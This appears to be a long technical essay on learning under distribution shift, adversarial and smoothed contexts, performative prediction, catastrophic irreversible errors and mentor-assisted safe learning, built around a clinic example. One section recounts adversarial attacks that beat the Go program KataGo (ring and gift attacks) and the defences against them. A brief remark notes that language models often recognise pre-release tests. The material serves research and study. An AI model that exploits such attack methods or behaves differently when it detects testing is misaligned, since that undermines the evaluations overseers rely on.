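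The test also doesn't isolate reward shift. An older model can fall behind because its training data included few patients like this year's, or because similar patients now have different outcomes. Ji and colleagues cite a case of the first kind, in which the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a sepsis alert that began giving spurious warnings in April 2020, when the pandemic changed the mix of patients.

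When two populations hardly overlap, data can't separate the two causes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in outcomes given inputs is not well defined when one population contains inputs that the other lacks. It proposes a replacement that can be estimated from finite samples, but no measure can supply the missing outcomes. For example, a clinic that had never treated anyone over 76 could not tell from its own records whether drug A had stopped working for those patients or had never worked for them.

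## When an adversary chooses the contexts

Suppose each drug's recovery chances at a given age stay the same, but somebody who wants the clinic's system to fail now decides which patient comes next. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of patients in advance. An adaptive adversary sees which drug each patient gets and how the patient does before choosing the next patient.

Against such an adversary, Suk and Kpotufe's bound loses the benefit of the margin, since every patient can be close to a tie. If the old records leave a gap in the range of ages, the adversary can send only patients from that gap. The transfer exponent γ is then infinite, and the old records add nothing to the guarantee. If the source is instead spread evenly over a d-dimensional space, γ is at most d whatever the adversary sends, because every ball of diameter r has a source share of order r^d and a target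 share of at most 1. With 8,000 evenly spread patients, the clinic has 400 in each band of three and a half years, and no choice of new patients can raise regret above a few times 0.05 per patient.

### Unfamiliar cells run out

Slivkins gives the rate that remains in *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information*. For Lipschitz rewards and any sequence of contexts fixed before the first round, total regret over T rounds is at most of order

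T^(1−1/(2+d))·log T,

where d is the dimension of the set from which the adversary can choose. With d = 2 and a million rounds, this is about 0.03 per round, leaving out the logarithm. Suk and Kpotufe's rate for random contexts with α = 1 gives 0.004.

Per-round regret still falls towards zero because a bounded space has finitely many cells of any given size. A cell of side r needs about 1/r² visits before the system can tell apart arms that differ by r, and there are about r^(−d) such cells. The adversary can therefore send at most about r^(−(2+d)) contexts to cells that have had too few visits. The table shows how many rounds the adversary can keep per-round regret near a given level, ignoring constants.

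| Side of cell, and rough regret per round | Rounds, d = 2 | Rounds, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 | 4 million |
| 1/4 | 256 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 1/8 | 4,096 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 1/16 | 65,536 | 3 × 10^26 |

At a million contexts a day, an adversary in two dimensions uses up the cells of side 1/8 in about six minutes. In 20 dimensions, using up even the larger cells of side 1/4 would take 48,000 years. The guarantee that regret eventually falls holds in both cases, but it has no practical use in the second.

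Slivkins also proves that an adversary can cause this much regret, up to a logarithmic factor. In his construction, the contexts are N well-separated points that arrive repeatedly in a fixed order. At each point one arm, chosen at random, is better than the others by r/8, and finding it at one point doesn't help find it at any other. After about N/r² rounds, the total regret of any algorithm is of order N/r. The adversary is oblivious, and the result holds even for a system that knows the whole sequence of contexts.

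An adaptive adversary should not be able to cause much more regret than one that fixes the contexts in advance. Slivkins states the upper bound for fixed contexts, but the main steps of his proof require only that each reward has the right mean, given the context and the arm. An adaptive adversary can watch the system and avoid wasting rounds in cells where the system happened to learn quickly, but it can't add cells to the space.

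The shape of the reward functions can reduce the damage further. A refined bound by Slivkins leaves out cells where one arm is best throughout the neighbourhood. In the clinic, only cells of side r within about 20r of the age where the drugs tie then count, and their number stays the same as r shrinks. Total regret is therefore of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, or T^(−1/2) per patient. This is better than the general rate of T^(−1/3) but worse than the T^(−2/3) for randomly arriving patients.

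The dimension d can also be larger when an adversary chooses the contexts. In the earlier example of a clinic that records ten blood values, all determined by age, real patients' records lie along a curve, so d = 1. Somebody who submits forged records can combine the ten values freely, so d = 10. The number of rounds needed to use up cells of side 1/4 then rises from 64 to about 17 million.

All these counts are for a system that keeps learning. If a frozen policy gives the wrong drug at some age, an adversary who finds that age can keep sending patients of that age, and the policy will make the same mistake each time.

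### Forcing errors with a threshold

Without smooth rewards, learning can fail even in one dimension. For example, a drug might be safe up to some exact age and lethal above it. The system predicts "safe" or "lethal" for each patient, then learns the truth whichever it predicted. It has to learn a single number, the age threshold.

An adaptive adversary who can predict the system's answers proceeds as follows.

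1. It sends a patient aged 55, the middle of the range.
2. If the system predicts "safe", the adversary makes the drug lethal at 55, so the threshold must be lower. If the system predicts "lethal", the adversary makes the drug safe, so the threshold must be higher.
3. It sends a patient from the middle of the remaining range and repeats the process.

The system is wrong every time, although some threshold always fits all the outcomes so far. Making the predictions random doesn't solve the problem, even if the adversary can't react to them. The adversary can toss a coin for each outcome before the first patient arrives, and the tosses determine the patients' ages and a threshold that fits every outcome. Any system is still wrong half the time on average.

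The search can go on forever only if ages have unlimited precision. If the clinic records age to the nearest day, there are about 25,600 possible ages between 20 and 90, and the adversary runs out of useful ages after about 15 patients.

With smooth rewards, the same search does almost no harm. Each step brings the patients closer to the age at which the drugs work equally well, so a wrong choice adds less and less regret. In the original clinic, the search would add at most 0.6 to total regret even if it never ended.

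Two measures of complexity describe the difference. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules, which governs learning from independent examples, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The Littlestone dimension, which governs learning from an arbitrary sequence, is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force while some rule in the class still fits all the answers. For thresholds, the VC dimension is 1 and the Littlestone dimension is infinite (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011, *Online Learning*).

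### Smoothed adversaries

The search works because the adversary can choose exact ages. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari removed that ability by adapting smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng had introduced to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice even though it can be very slow in the worst case. In the modern version, the adversary picks a distribution in each round, and the context is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that its density at every context is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution.

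This is the bounded density ratio from the theory of covariate shift, with b = 1/σ, except that the distribution can now change every round in response to the system. The nursing-home contract, with a ratio of 50, corresponds to σ = 0.02. With σ = 1 the contexts are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary can choose almost any context.

In the threshold example, suppose σ = 0.01 and the base distribution is uniform. The adversary can halve the uncertain range about seven times as before, until the range covers less than 1% of all ages. The density limit then prevents the adversary from putting every patient in the range, and each halving doubles the wait for the next patient who falls in it. Over a million patients, the adversary can halve the range roughly 20 more times. The total is about 27 errors, compared with half a million on average when the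 adversary can choose exact ages.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove a general result of this kind for classification, even when the adversary also chooses the labels. For a class of VC dimension v, regret against the best rule in the class is at most of order

√(T·v·ln(T/(vσ))) + v·ln(T/(vσ)),

up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound nearly matches it. With v = 1, σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 0.0043 per round. Lowering σ to one in a million raises it only to 0.0053.

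Adaptive adversaries were the hard part of the proof. Against an oblivious smoothed adversary, contexts in different rounds are independent, so the usual theory for independent data needs little change. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020), by the same three researchers, explains that this argument breaks down when the adversary can react. Their 2021 paper gets round the problem by hiding each context among independent draws. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, give a simpler version:

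1. Draw k contexts independently from the base distribution.
2. Keep each one with probability σ times its density ratio, which is at most 1.
3. Pick one of the kept contexts at random. It has exactly the distribution that the adversary wanted.

The procedure fails in a given round only if it keeps none of the k contexts, which has probability (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, about 1,840 draws per round are enough for a 99% chance that it never fails. If it never fails, the adversary's million contexts are a subset of 1.8 billion independent draws. If too few of those draws fall in some region to do harm, the same is true of the adversary's contexts.

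**When the base distribution is unknown.** A deployed system may not know the base distribution, and this turns out to matter a lot. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, study the prediction of numbers chosen by an adversary, with squared error as the loss. For a class of complexity v, they show that regret of order

√((1/σ − 1)·v·T)

is achievable, apart from logarithms and an additive term of order v. No algorithm can improve on this rate for linear predictors with at least two features. The adversary's concentration now enters through 1/σ instead of its logarithm.

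Access to the base distribution matters greatly when there are many features. Suppose an adversary can submit any record, but random noise then moves each feature by up to a twentieth of its range in either direction. With two features σ is about 0.01, and with 20 it is about 10^−20. Flat boundaries in 20 features have VC dimension 21. If the system is given the base distribution, which is uniform here, the classification bound is about 0.035 per round after a million rounds. If it isn't, a bound with 1/σ in it guarantees nothing until about 2 × 10^21 rounds.

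Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, also find that learning to predict probabilities is harder when the learner doesn't know the base distribution. Their bound for an oblivious adversary depends on the same complexity measure as learning from independent data, while their bound for an adaptive adversary depends on a larger one. So the adversary's ability to react may matter more when the base distribution is unknown.

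Chen and Yu's algorithm is also impractical to compute, because it tracks (2T + 1)^T hypotheses, or about 17 trillion for ten rounds. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical alternative for classification. Before each prediction, its algorithm adds fresh random noise to the weight of every past record and refits the rule once. Without the noise, a single flipped label could change the rule drastically, and an adversary could exploit that. The algorithm doesn't need to know the base distribution or σ, and its regret is of order v·√(T/σ), only a factor of √v above the best possible.

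In these results the system learns the right answer after every round, whereas a bandit learns only the reward of the arm it played. Block and colleagues extend their method to contextual bandits with fixed rewards, a known base distribution and a known class that contains the true reward function. Choosing among K arms can make a context-arm pair at most K times as concentrated as the context alone, so the pairs are still smooth, with σ/K in place of σ. For a class of fixed VC dimension, the bound on per-round regret falls roughly as T^(−1/4). Block and colleagues note that this rate isn't optimal, and the bound has large constants. With two arms, σ = 0.01 and v = 1, it drops below 1 only after about 6 × 10^15 rounds.

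The smoothness assumption suits an adversary, such as a referral office, that controls which group of people arrives but not which individual. It is a poor fit when someone can type in an exact input and send it again.

### When the adversary sets the rewards too

If the adversary also controls the rewards, no system can match the total reward from choosing the best arm in every round. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides which of two arms gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 0. Choosing the best arm every time would collect T over T rounds, but any system collects about T/2. Even an oblivious adversary can do this.

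Researchers therefore compare the system with something weaker, usually the best fixed policy in hindsight. This is the single rule, from a class Π chosen in advance, that would have earned the most over the whole sequence. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes an algorithm called Exp4, which treats each policy as an expert. It keeps a weight for every policy, chooses arms according to the weighted advice, and raises the weights of policies whose advice has paid off. Its regret against the best policy is at most of order

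√(K·T·log|Π|),

where |Π| is the number of policies. A lower bound matches this up to a factor of √(log K).

For the clinic, Π could contain all 142 rules that give one drug below some whole-year age and the other drug above it. The formula then gives a bound of about 0.035 per patient over 8,000 patients. Allowing any assignment of the two drugs to 20 age bands would increase the number of policies to about a million and raise the bound by only 70%, but Exp4 would have to update a million weights after each patient.

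If each cell of side r in a finer grid can have its own arm, log|Π| is of order r^(−d)·log K. Balancing the resulting regret against the error from using one arm per cell gives a rate of T^(1−1/(2+d)), apart from logarithms. Slivkins observes that Exp4 achieves this rate, which is the same as for fixed rewards. So the rate need not get worse when an adversary chooses the rewards too, but the guarantee is weaker because it compares against a weaker benchmark.

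How much less depends on how well the best fixed policy does. In the coin-toss example, that policy earns about half the maximum, so a system can have almost no regret against it and still be wrong about half the time. Drug resistance is a less extreme case. If the resistance appears halfway through the sequence, drug A cures 44% of 27-year-olds on average and drug B cures 42%, so drug A is the better fixed choice. A system that always gives drug A has zero regret by this standard, although switching drugs when the resistance appeared would have cured 54% of these patients.

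The comparison is also harder to interpret when the adversary is adaptive. Suppose spammers reword their messages whenever a filter blocks them. In hindsight, some other fixed filter might have caught nearly all the messages they sent. But the spammers wrote those messages to get past the filter in use and would have written different ones against the other filter. Low regret shows that the system did well on the sequence that occurred, not that it chose a good strategy against this opponent.

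Another option is to limit the adversary's control over the rewards. Slivkins shows that if each arm's expected reward can change only slightly per round, the system can stay fairly close to the best current arm. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) relaxes the benchmark instead and obtains regret bounds based on the VC dimension.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go gives unusually clear evidence of what an adversary can do by choosing contexts alone. The rules are fixed, so the value of good play in a given position is fixed too, and an opponent can only steer the game towards positions that the program handles badly. Go doesn't fit the bandit model exactly, because each move affects later positions and the result comes only at the end. The smoothness assumption also fails, because two positions that differ only in the placement of one stone can have different winners.

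In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They froze one version and trained a second program only to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

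The first attack made KataGo end games too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version that did not search ahead, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. The researchers blocked it with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker that gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines 4,096 positions per move, but the new attacker won 97.3% of games at that setting, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

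Amateurs easily beat the attacker. KataGo's average strength was therefore a poor guide to its performance in positions that its usual opponents never produce. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs without retraining, and human experts learned to carry it out without help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training games. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the program beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without any search. A later version never lost to it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against this defence and two others. One of the two alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of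 the board directly.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
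| The same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Results are similar for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, described in *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to known ring positions.

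The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker almost never won once the program searched more deeply, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. The program trained over nine rounds could beat all eight earlier attackers in the series. But each defence was still vulnerable to the next attacker, which often needed only a small share of the victim's computing power (6% for the gift attack and less than 5% for the separately trained attacker).

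The pattern resembles the cell count in that training on one attack makes one region familiar, and the adversary moves to another. To a human player, most of the successful attacks are minor variations on the same ring, and the same defence works against all of them. The programs evidently did not represent them as similar, so experience with one variation carried over poorly to the next. Large language models can also fail badly when someone deliberately searches for inputs that defeat them.

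None of the Go programs learned while under attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while attackers are still looking for a weakness, which is closer to what a bandit algorithm does. But the attackers in these experiments practised on private copies of the programs, so an operator would have had nothing to learn from until the finished attack appeared in a real game. Anyone with the updated program could then start practising again.

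## When the system's own actions cause the shift or do lasting harm

A system's actions can change the contexts it later faces, even when nobody wants it to fail. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Suk and Kpotufe's theorem rules out such feedback by assuming that the next context does not depend on the last action. It also assumes that a mistake loses at most one round's reward, which is false if a treatment error kills a patient.

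### Retraining on data that the system has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they forecast. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces its own distribution of contexts and outcomes, D(θ). Operators usually respond to the resulting shift by retraining on the latest data:

θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t).

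A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on how strongly the data respond. Suppose changing θ by some amount moves the distribution by at most ε times that amount, in Wasserstein distance. Let β limit how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and let h be the loss's minimum curvature. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/h. If εβ/h is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model. Otherwise it can fail to converge. For squared error, β = h, so the condition is ε < 1.

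Suppose the clinic publishes a forecast of its waiting time, and long forecasts keep some patients away. When the forecast is θ minutes, the actual wait is 90 − εθ minutes, or zero if that is negative. Each week the clinic replaces its forecast with the wait it just observed.

| Retrainings | Forecast, ε = 0.5 | Forecast, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 67.5 | 36 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 46.8 |
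| 3 | 61.9 | 33.8 |
| 4 | 59.1 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 60.5 | 30.7 |

With ε = 0.5, the forecast converges to 60 minutes, which matches the actual wait. With ε = 1.2, a forecast of about 41 minutes would be correct, but each retraining overshoots it by more than the one before. The forecast reaches zero after 13 retrainings and then alternates between 0 and 90 minutes.

In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues based on 18,357 credit records, applicants adjusted three of their ten features to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little and failed to settle when they could change a lot. A version that took one gradient step per round also converged for small ε, even though none of the ε values tested met the theorem's condition for that version to converge. An operator who finds that the condition fails therefore can't conclude that retraining will diverge.

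*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on data from several past deployments converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on only the latest data. If the clinic forecasts the average of all the waits it has observed, its forecasts for ε = 1.2 become 45, 36, 41.4, 41.0 and settle at the correct value.

Real retraining also has errors, which matter most near the threshold. Suppose each retraining multiplies the distance from equilibrium by at most a, with a below 1, and adds an error of at most η. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which covers several learners retraining at once, shows that the distance eventually falls to η/(1−a) or less. For errors of up to 5 minutes, this bound is 10 minutes if a = 0.5 and 100 minutes if a = 0.95.

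Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, make no assumption about how people respond. They run an online learning algorithm whose total regret over T rounds, measured against the best single model in hindsight, is at most R. If the operator then picks at random among the T deployed models, this mixture is stable to within R/T, meaning that on the data the mixture produces, no single model's average loss is more than R/T below the mixture's. The proof works because such regret guarantees hold even against an adaptive adversary, and a population that reacts to each model is a special case of one.

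The response to a system's predictions can change outcomes abruptly. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. In such cases a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally hard.

### Losses that arrive through later contexts

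A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might achieve lower loss on the data it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is close to the model with the lowest such loss if the loss has enough curvature and the data respond only weakly to the model. When a system chooses actions, the gap between the two models can be large.

Suppose the clinic treats chronic pain with either a strong painkiller or physiotherapy. A patient who takes the painkiller returns the next month dependent on it, and a month of physiotherapy ends the dependence. The table gives the chance of a good month.

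| Patient on arrival | Painkiller | Physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Not dependent | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Dependent | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The painkiller is the better arm in both contexts. A system that always prescribes it has zero regret by the bandit definition, but from the second month on its patients have a good month only 20% of the time. One that always prescribes physiotherapy has a regret of 0.1 per month but a success rate of 50%. More data would not help a bandit algorithm, because the better it learns the table, the more consistently it prescribes the painkiller.

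Bandit regret doesn't include this loss because, as in the spam-filter example, it compares choices only in the contexts that occurred, and different treatments would have led to different contexts. Farina and Perdomo's result has the same limitation, because the painkiller looks optimal on the data that its constant use produces.

Reinforcement learning, which models how actions change later situations, uses a different comparison. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, run the system and a reference policy separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. They split the difference into two parts:

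- State-based regret is the reference policy's reward in its own states minus what it would earn in the system's states.
- Action-based regret is what the reference policy would earn in the system's states minus what the system earns there.

If the reference policy always prescribes physiotherapy and the system always prescribes the painkiller, the state-based part of the loss is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per month after the first. The action-based part is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the total is 0.3. A bandit bound controls only the action-based part.

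Learning is harder under this definition because the system has to find out where its actions lead. The difficulty depends on the diameter D, roughly the number of rounds it takes to get from any state to any other. For S states, A actions and T rounds, *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents an algorithm with total regret of order √(D·S·A·T), apart from logarithms. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) cites a lower bound showing that every algorithm's worst-case regret grows with √D. With ten states, ten actions and a million rounds, the formula gives regret of about 0.045 per round if D = 20 and 0.45 if D = 2,000. If the system cannot return from some states, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

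An operator could also keep the bandit framework and treat each complete policy as an arm. The pain clinic has only four fixed policies, and trying each for several months would show that physiotherapy is best. But trying the million policies for two drugs and 20 age bands would take far too long, because each trial has to last long enough for the contexts to respond.

Recent work considers environments whose rules change in response to the deployed policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier methods reached only stable policies, which may be suboptimal, and aims for the optimal one. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the error bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with more rounds and is proportional to how strongly the environment's transitions respond to the policy.

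### When a single failure can't be undone

Suppose one arm has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible failure each time the system plays it. The chance of playing it 500 times without a failure is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Yet if each failure counts as the loss of one round's reward, those 500 trials add only about 5 to total regret, which is negligible over a million rounds. The algorithm is also slow to discard such an arm, because detecting a 0.01 drop in average reward takes on the order of 10,000 trials when ordinary rewards are noisy.

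A low average is therefore not enough. If each round carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the system has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) allows arbitrarily negative rewards. In its model, the system either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy that is known to work near one familiar context. The policy's reward may fall in proportion to the distance from that context. If very distant contexts are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, acting in the first round regardless of the context can have infinite expected regret. Many bandit algorithms do this because they start by trying every arm once. Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs avoids the problem, but a system that never sees a reasonably familiar context has no safe way to learn.

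### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the system another source of information, a mentor. In each round, the system either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the system's. The goal is for total regret, not just average regret per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, along with the share of rounds in which the system asks for help.

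The system never observes payoffs, since in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x. If the system faces x and copies what the mentor did for another input x′, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance:

|payoff(x, m(x)) − payoff(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if requests become rare, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from an interval and the system knows all of them in advance.

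The proof divides the interval into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and asking about one section gives no information about the rest. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests, with L = 1. The system never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average and 1 in 20,000 at most, but about 450,000 wrong actions leave only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

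**When requests can become rare.** The construction depends on a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern from section to section. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the absence of catastrophes. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs from a smoothed adversary. Their algorithm then combines two rules:

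1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with the answer. It uses these weights to choose a policy, which proposes an action.
2. If the mentor has never taken the proposed action for a sufficiently similar input, it asks for help. Otherwise it takes the action.

The first rule limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the harm from each one. With one feature and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the system makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 0.0001, for a total added risk of about 0.01. The system asks for help in about 10% of rounds.

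The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends the method to actions that change later states permanently. In its motivating example, one of two untried actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and no algorithm can tell which is which without help. The paper proves that regret against the mentor is at most T + 1 times the total added risk when the algorithm and the mentor each follow their own sequence of states. A departure from the mentor's path can lose all the remaining reward, so the total risk has to shrink for the average regret to shrink.

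The later algorithm needs fewer requests but carries more risk. The table shows what both papers' rates give for a million rounds, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Features | Total added risk | Rounds with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2025 | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2024 | 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 2025 | 10 | 0.53 | 53% |

With ten features, the system asks for help in most rounds and the guarantee is still almost useless. As with the covariate-shift bound, this is because covering a high-dimensional space takes so many cases. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest that an initial set of logged data could substantially reduce that number. They acknowledge that their method relies on a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has for complex inputs.

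The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. If each of a doctor's decisions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the doctor has a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without one, and a system that matches the doctor does no better.

### Making early mistakes cheap

A developer could run dangerous trials in a simulator, where no real patients would be harmed. The system could try every arm thousands of times and discard the harmful ones before it is used on real patients. This can remove much of the danger when the simulator is accurate and covers the cases that will occur.

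But simulated contexts also come from a source distribution, so a million simulated rounds may help only about as much as a thousand real ones. They are of little use for kinds of patient that the simulator leaves out. The simulated outcomes may also be wrong, which running the simulator for longer doesn't correct. Both papers on mentors consider training in a controlled setting, but argue that sufficiently general systems will still meet novel situations after deployment.

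Staged release uses real outcomes, so it avoids simulator errors, but the first patients bear the risk. It also takes many patients to rule out a rare failure. If 30,000 patients receive a drug without a catastrophe, the clinic can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1 in 10,000, on average, for patients like them. If only 2% of them were over 76, the clinic has data on just 600 patients in that group and can rule out only risks above about 0.5% for them. At a risk of 0.5%, the clinic would have more than a 99% chance of at least one catastrophe among its next 1,000 nursing-home patients.

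A small first stage can also hide a system's effects on its own contexts. A navigation app with 1% of drivers can send them all down the same street without causing a jam, so a pilot of that size can't show how traffic will respond when everyone uses the app. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses this difference between a sample and the population. In its worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also describes a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

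## Checking a live system against the assumptions

A pilot can miss problems that appear only at full scale, so an operator has to keep checking after release. The operator can see which contexts arrive and the rewards of the chosen arms, but not the rewards of the other arms or the kinds of context that have not appeared yet.

### Estimating the transfer exponent

The definition of γ suggests estimating it by dividing the share of old contexts within a radius r of a deployed context by the share of new contexts within the same radius, then repeating with smaller values of r. If the ratio behaves like r^γ, plotting it against r on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope γ.

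Suppose the clinic has 8,000 old records that become scarce around age 55, while its new patients come evenly from all ages.

| Radius around age 55 | Share of new patients | Old share divided by new share | Old records in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.20 | 640 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.05 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.0125 | 10 |

Each time the radius halves, the ratio falls to a quarter, so the slope is log 4/log 2 = 2. Halving the radius again would leave about one old record. Even the last row is uncertain, because it could easily have had 7 or 13 records by chance instead of 10, which would make the slope between the last two rows 2.5 or 1.6.

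More data would not remove every difficulty in estimating γ. It depends on the worst-covered place, and the steepest of thousands of noisy slopes is often steep because of chance variation in the counts. γ also depends on radii too small to measure. If the old records stopped thinning out within 0.01 of age 55, the true exponent would be 0, but the measured slope of 2 would still be more useful at this sample size.

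An average over deployed contexts, such as Pathak and colleagues' average of 1/P(B), is steadier than a search for the worst context. An operator can calculate it at the cell size the system uses, without extrapolating to a cell size of zero. But a single ball with no old contexts in it makes the estimate infinite, so it makes sense to report separately the share of deployed contexts that have no old neighbours.

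With many features, nearly all small balls are empty. If a million old records are spread evenly over ten independent features, a cube has to span 32% of each feature's range to hold ten records. With 20 features it has to span 56%, so a cube with sides half the full range would already hold fewer than ten. With this many features, the method works only if the contexts lie on a set of much lower dimension.

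Each context may also depend on the one before, as when the same patients return every month. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (2023) shows that for such data even a correct value of γ can't by itself reliably indicate how much the shift slows learning.

Then there are the contexts nobody has seen. After N independent deployment samples, a region that holds 3/N of the target mass has still gone unseen with probability

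(1 − 3/N)^N ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 5%.

With 10,000 samples, such a region holds 0.03% of contexts. A system that makes a million decisions a day would encounter about 300 contexts from that region daily, and γ could be infinite there. Samples from a pre-release test are even less reliable because recent language models often classify their inputs as likely tests, so test contexts may be distinguishable from real use.

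### Flagging unfamiliar contexts and requesting labels

The operator can tell whether a single case is familiar without knowing γ, from the count that Algorithm 1 uses to choose its cells. A context is unfamiliar at scale r if its cell of side r holds fewer than about 1/r² old contexts. Before the nursing-home contract, the clinic had enough records in an 83-year-old's cell at side 1/8 but not at side 1/16, so the records supported only a coarse judgement about such a patient.

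A flagged case can go to a human, as in the work on asking a mentor for help. If expert answers are expensive, the operator will want to request them only when they would improve later decisions. Kpotufe and Martinet give a procedure for choosing these cases in classification, where a label shows which answer was right. It starts with n_P labelled source records and a batch of n_Q unlabelled target contexts.

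1. Put all the source records in a set R.
2. Choose a number k, and for each target context find its 2k nearest neighbours among all contexts, old and new.
3. If fewer than k of those neighbours belong to R, add the context to R.
4. Repeat with k doubled, until k reaches about half the size of the larger sample.
5. Request labels for the target contexts in R, and classify by a vote among labelled neighbours.

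The smallest k depends on the sample size and the confidence required. For the clinic it is about 25. If 100 nursing-home patients arrive, they join 160 existing patients over 76, so about 31 of a new patient's 50 nearest neighbours already have labels and the procedure requests hardly any more. If 1,000 arrive, only about 7 of the 50 have labels. The procedure, checking patients one at a time, would then request roughly 420 labels, after which about half of the patients over 76 would have one.

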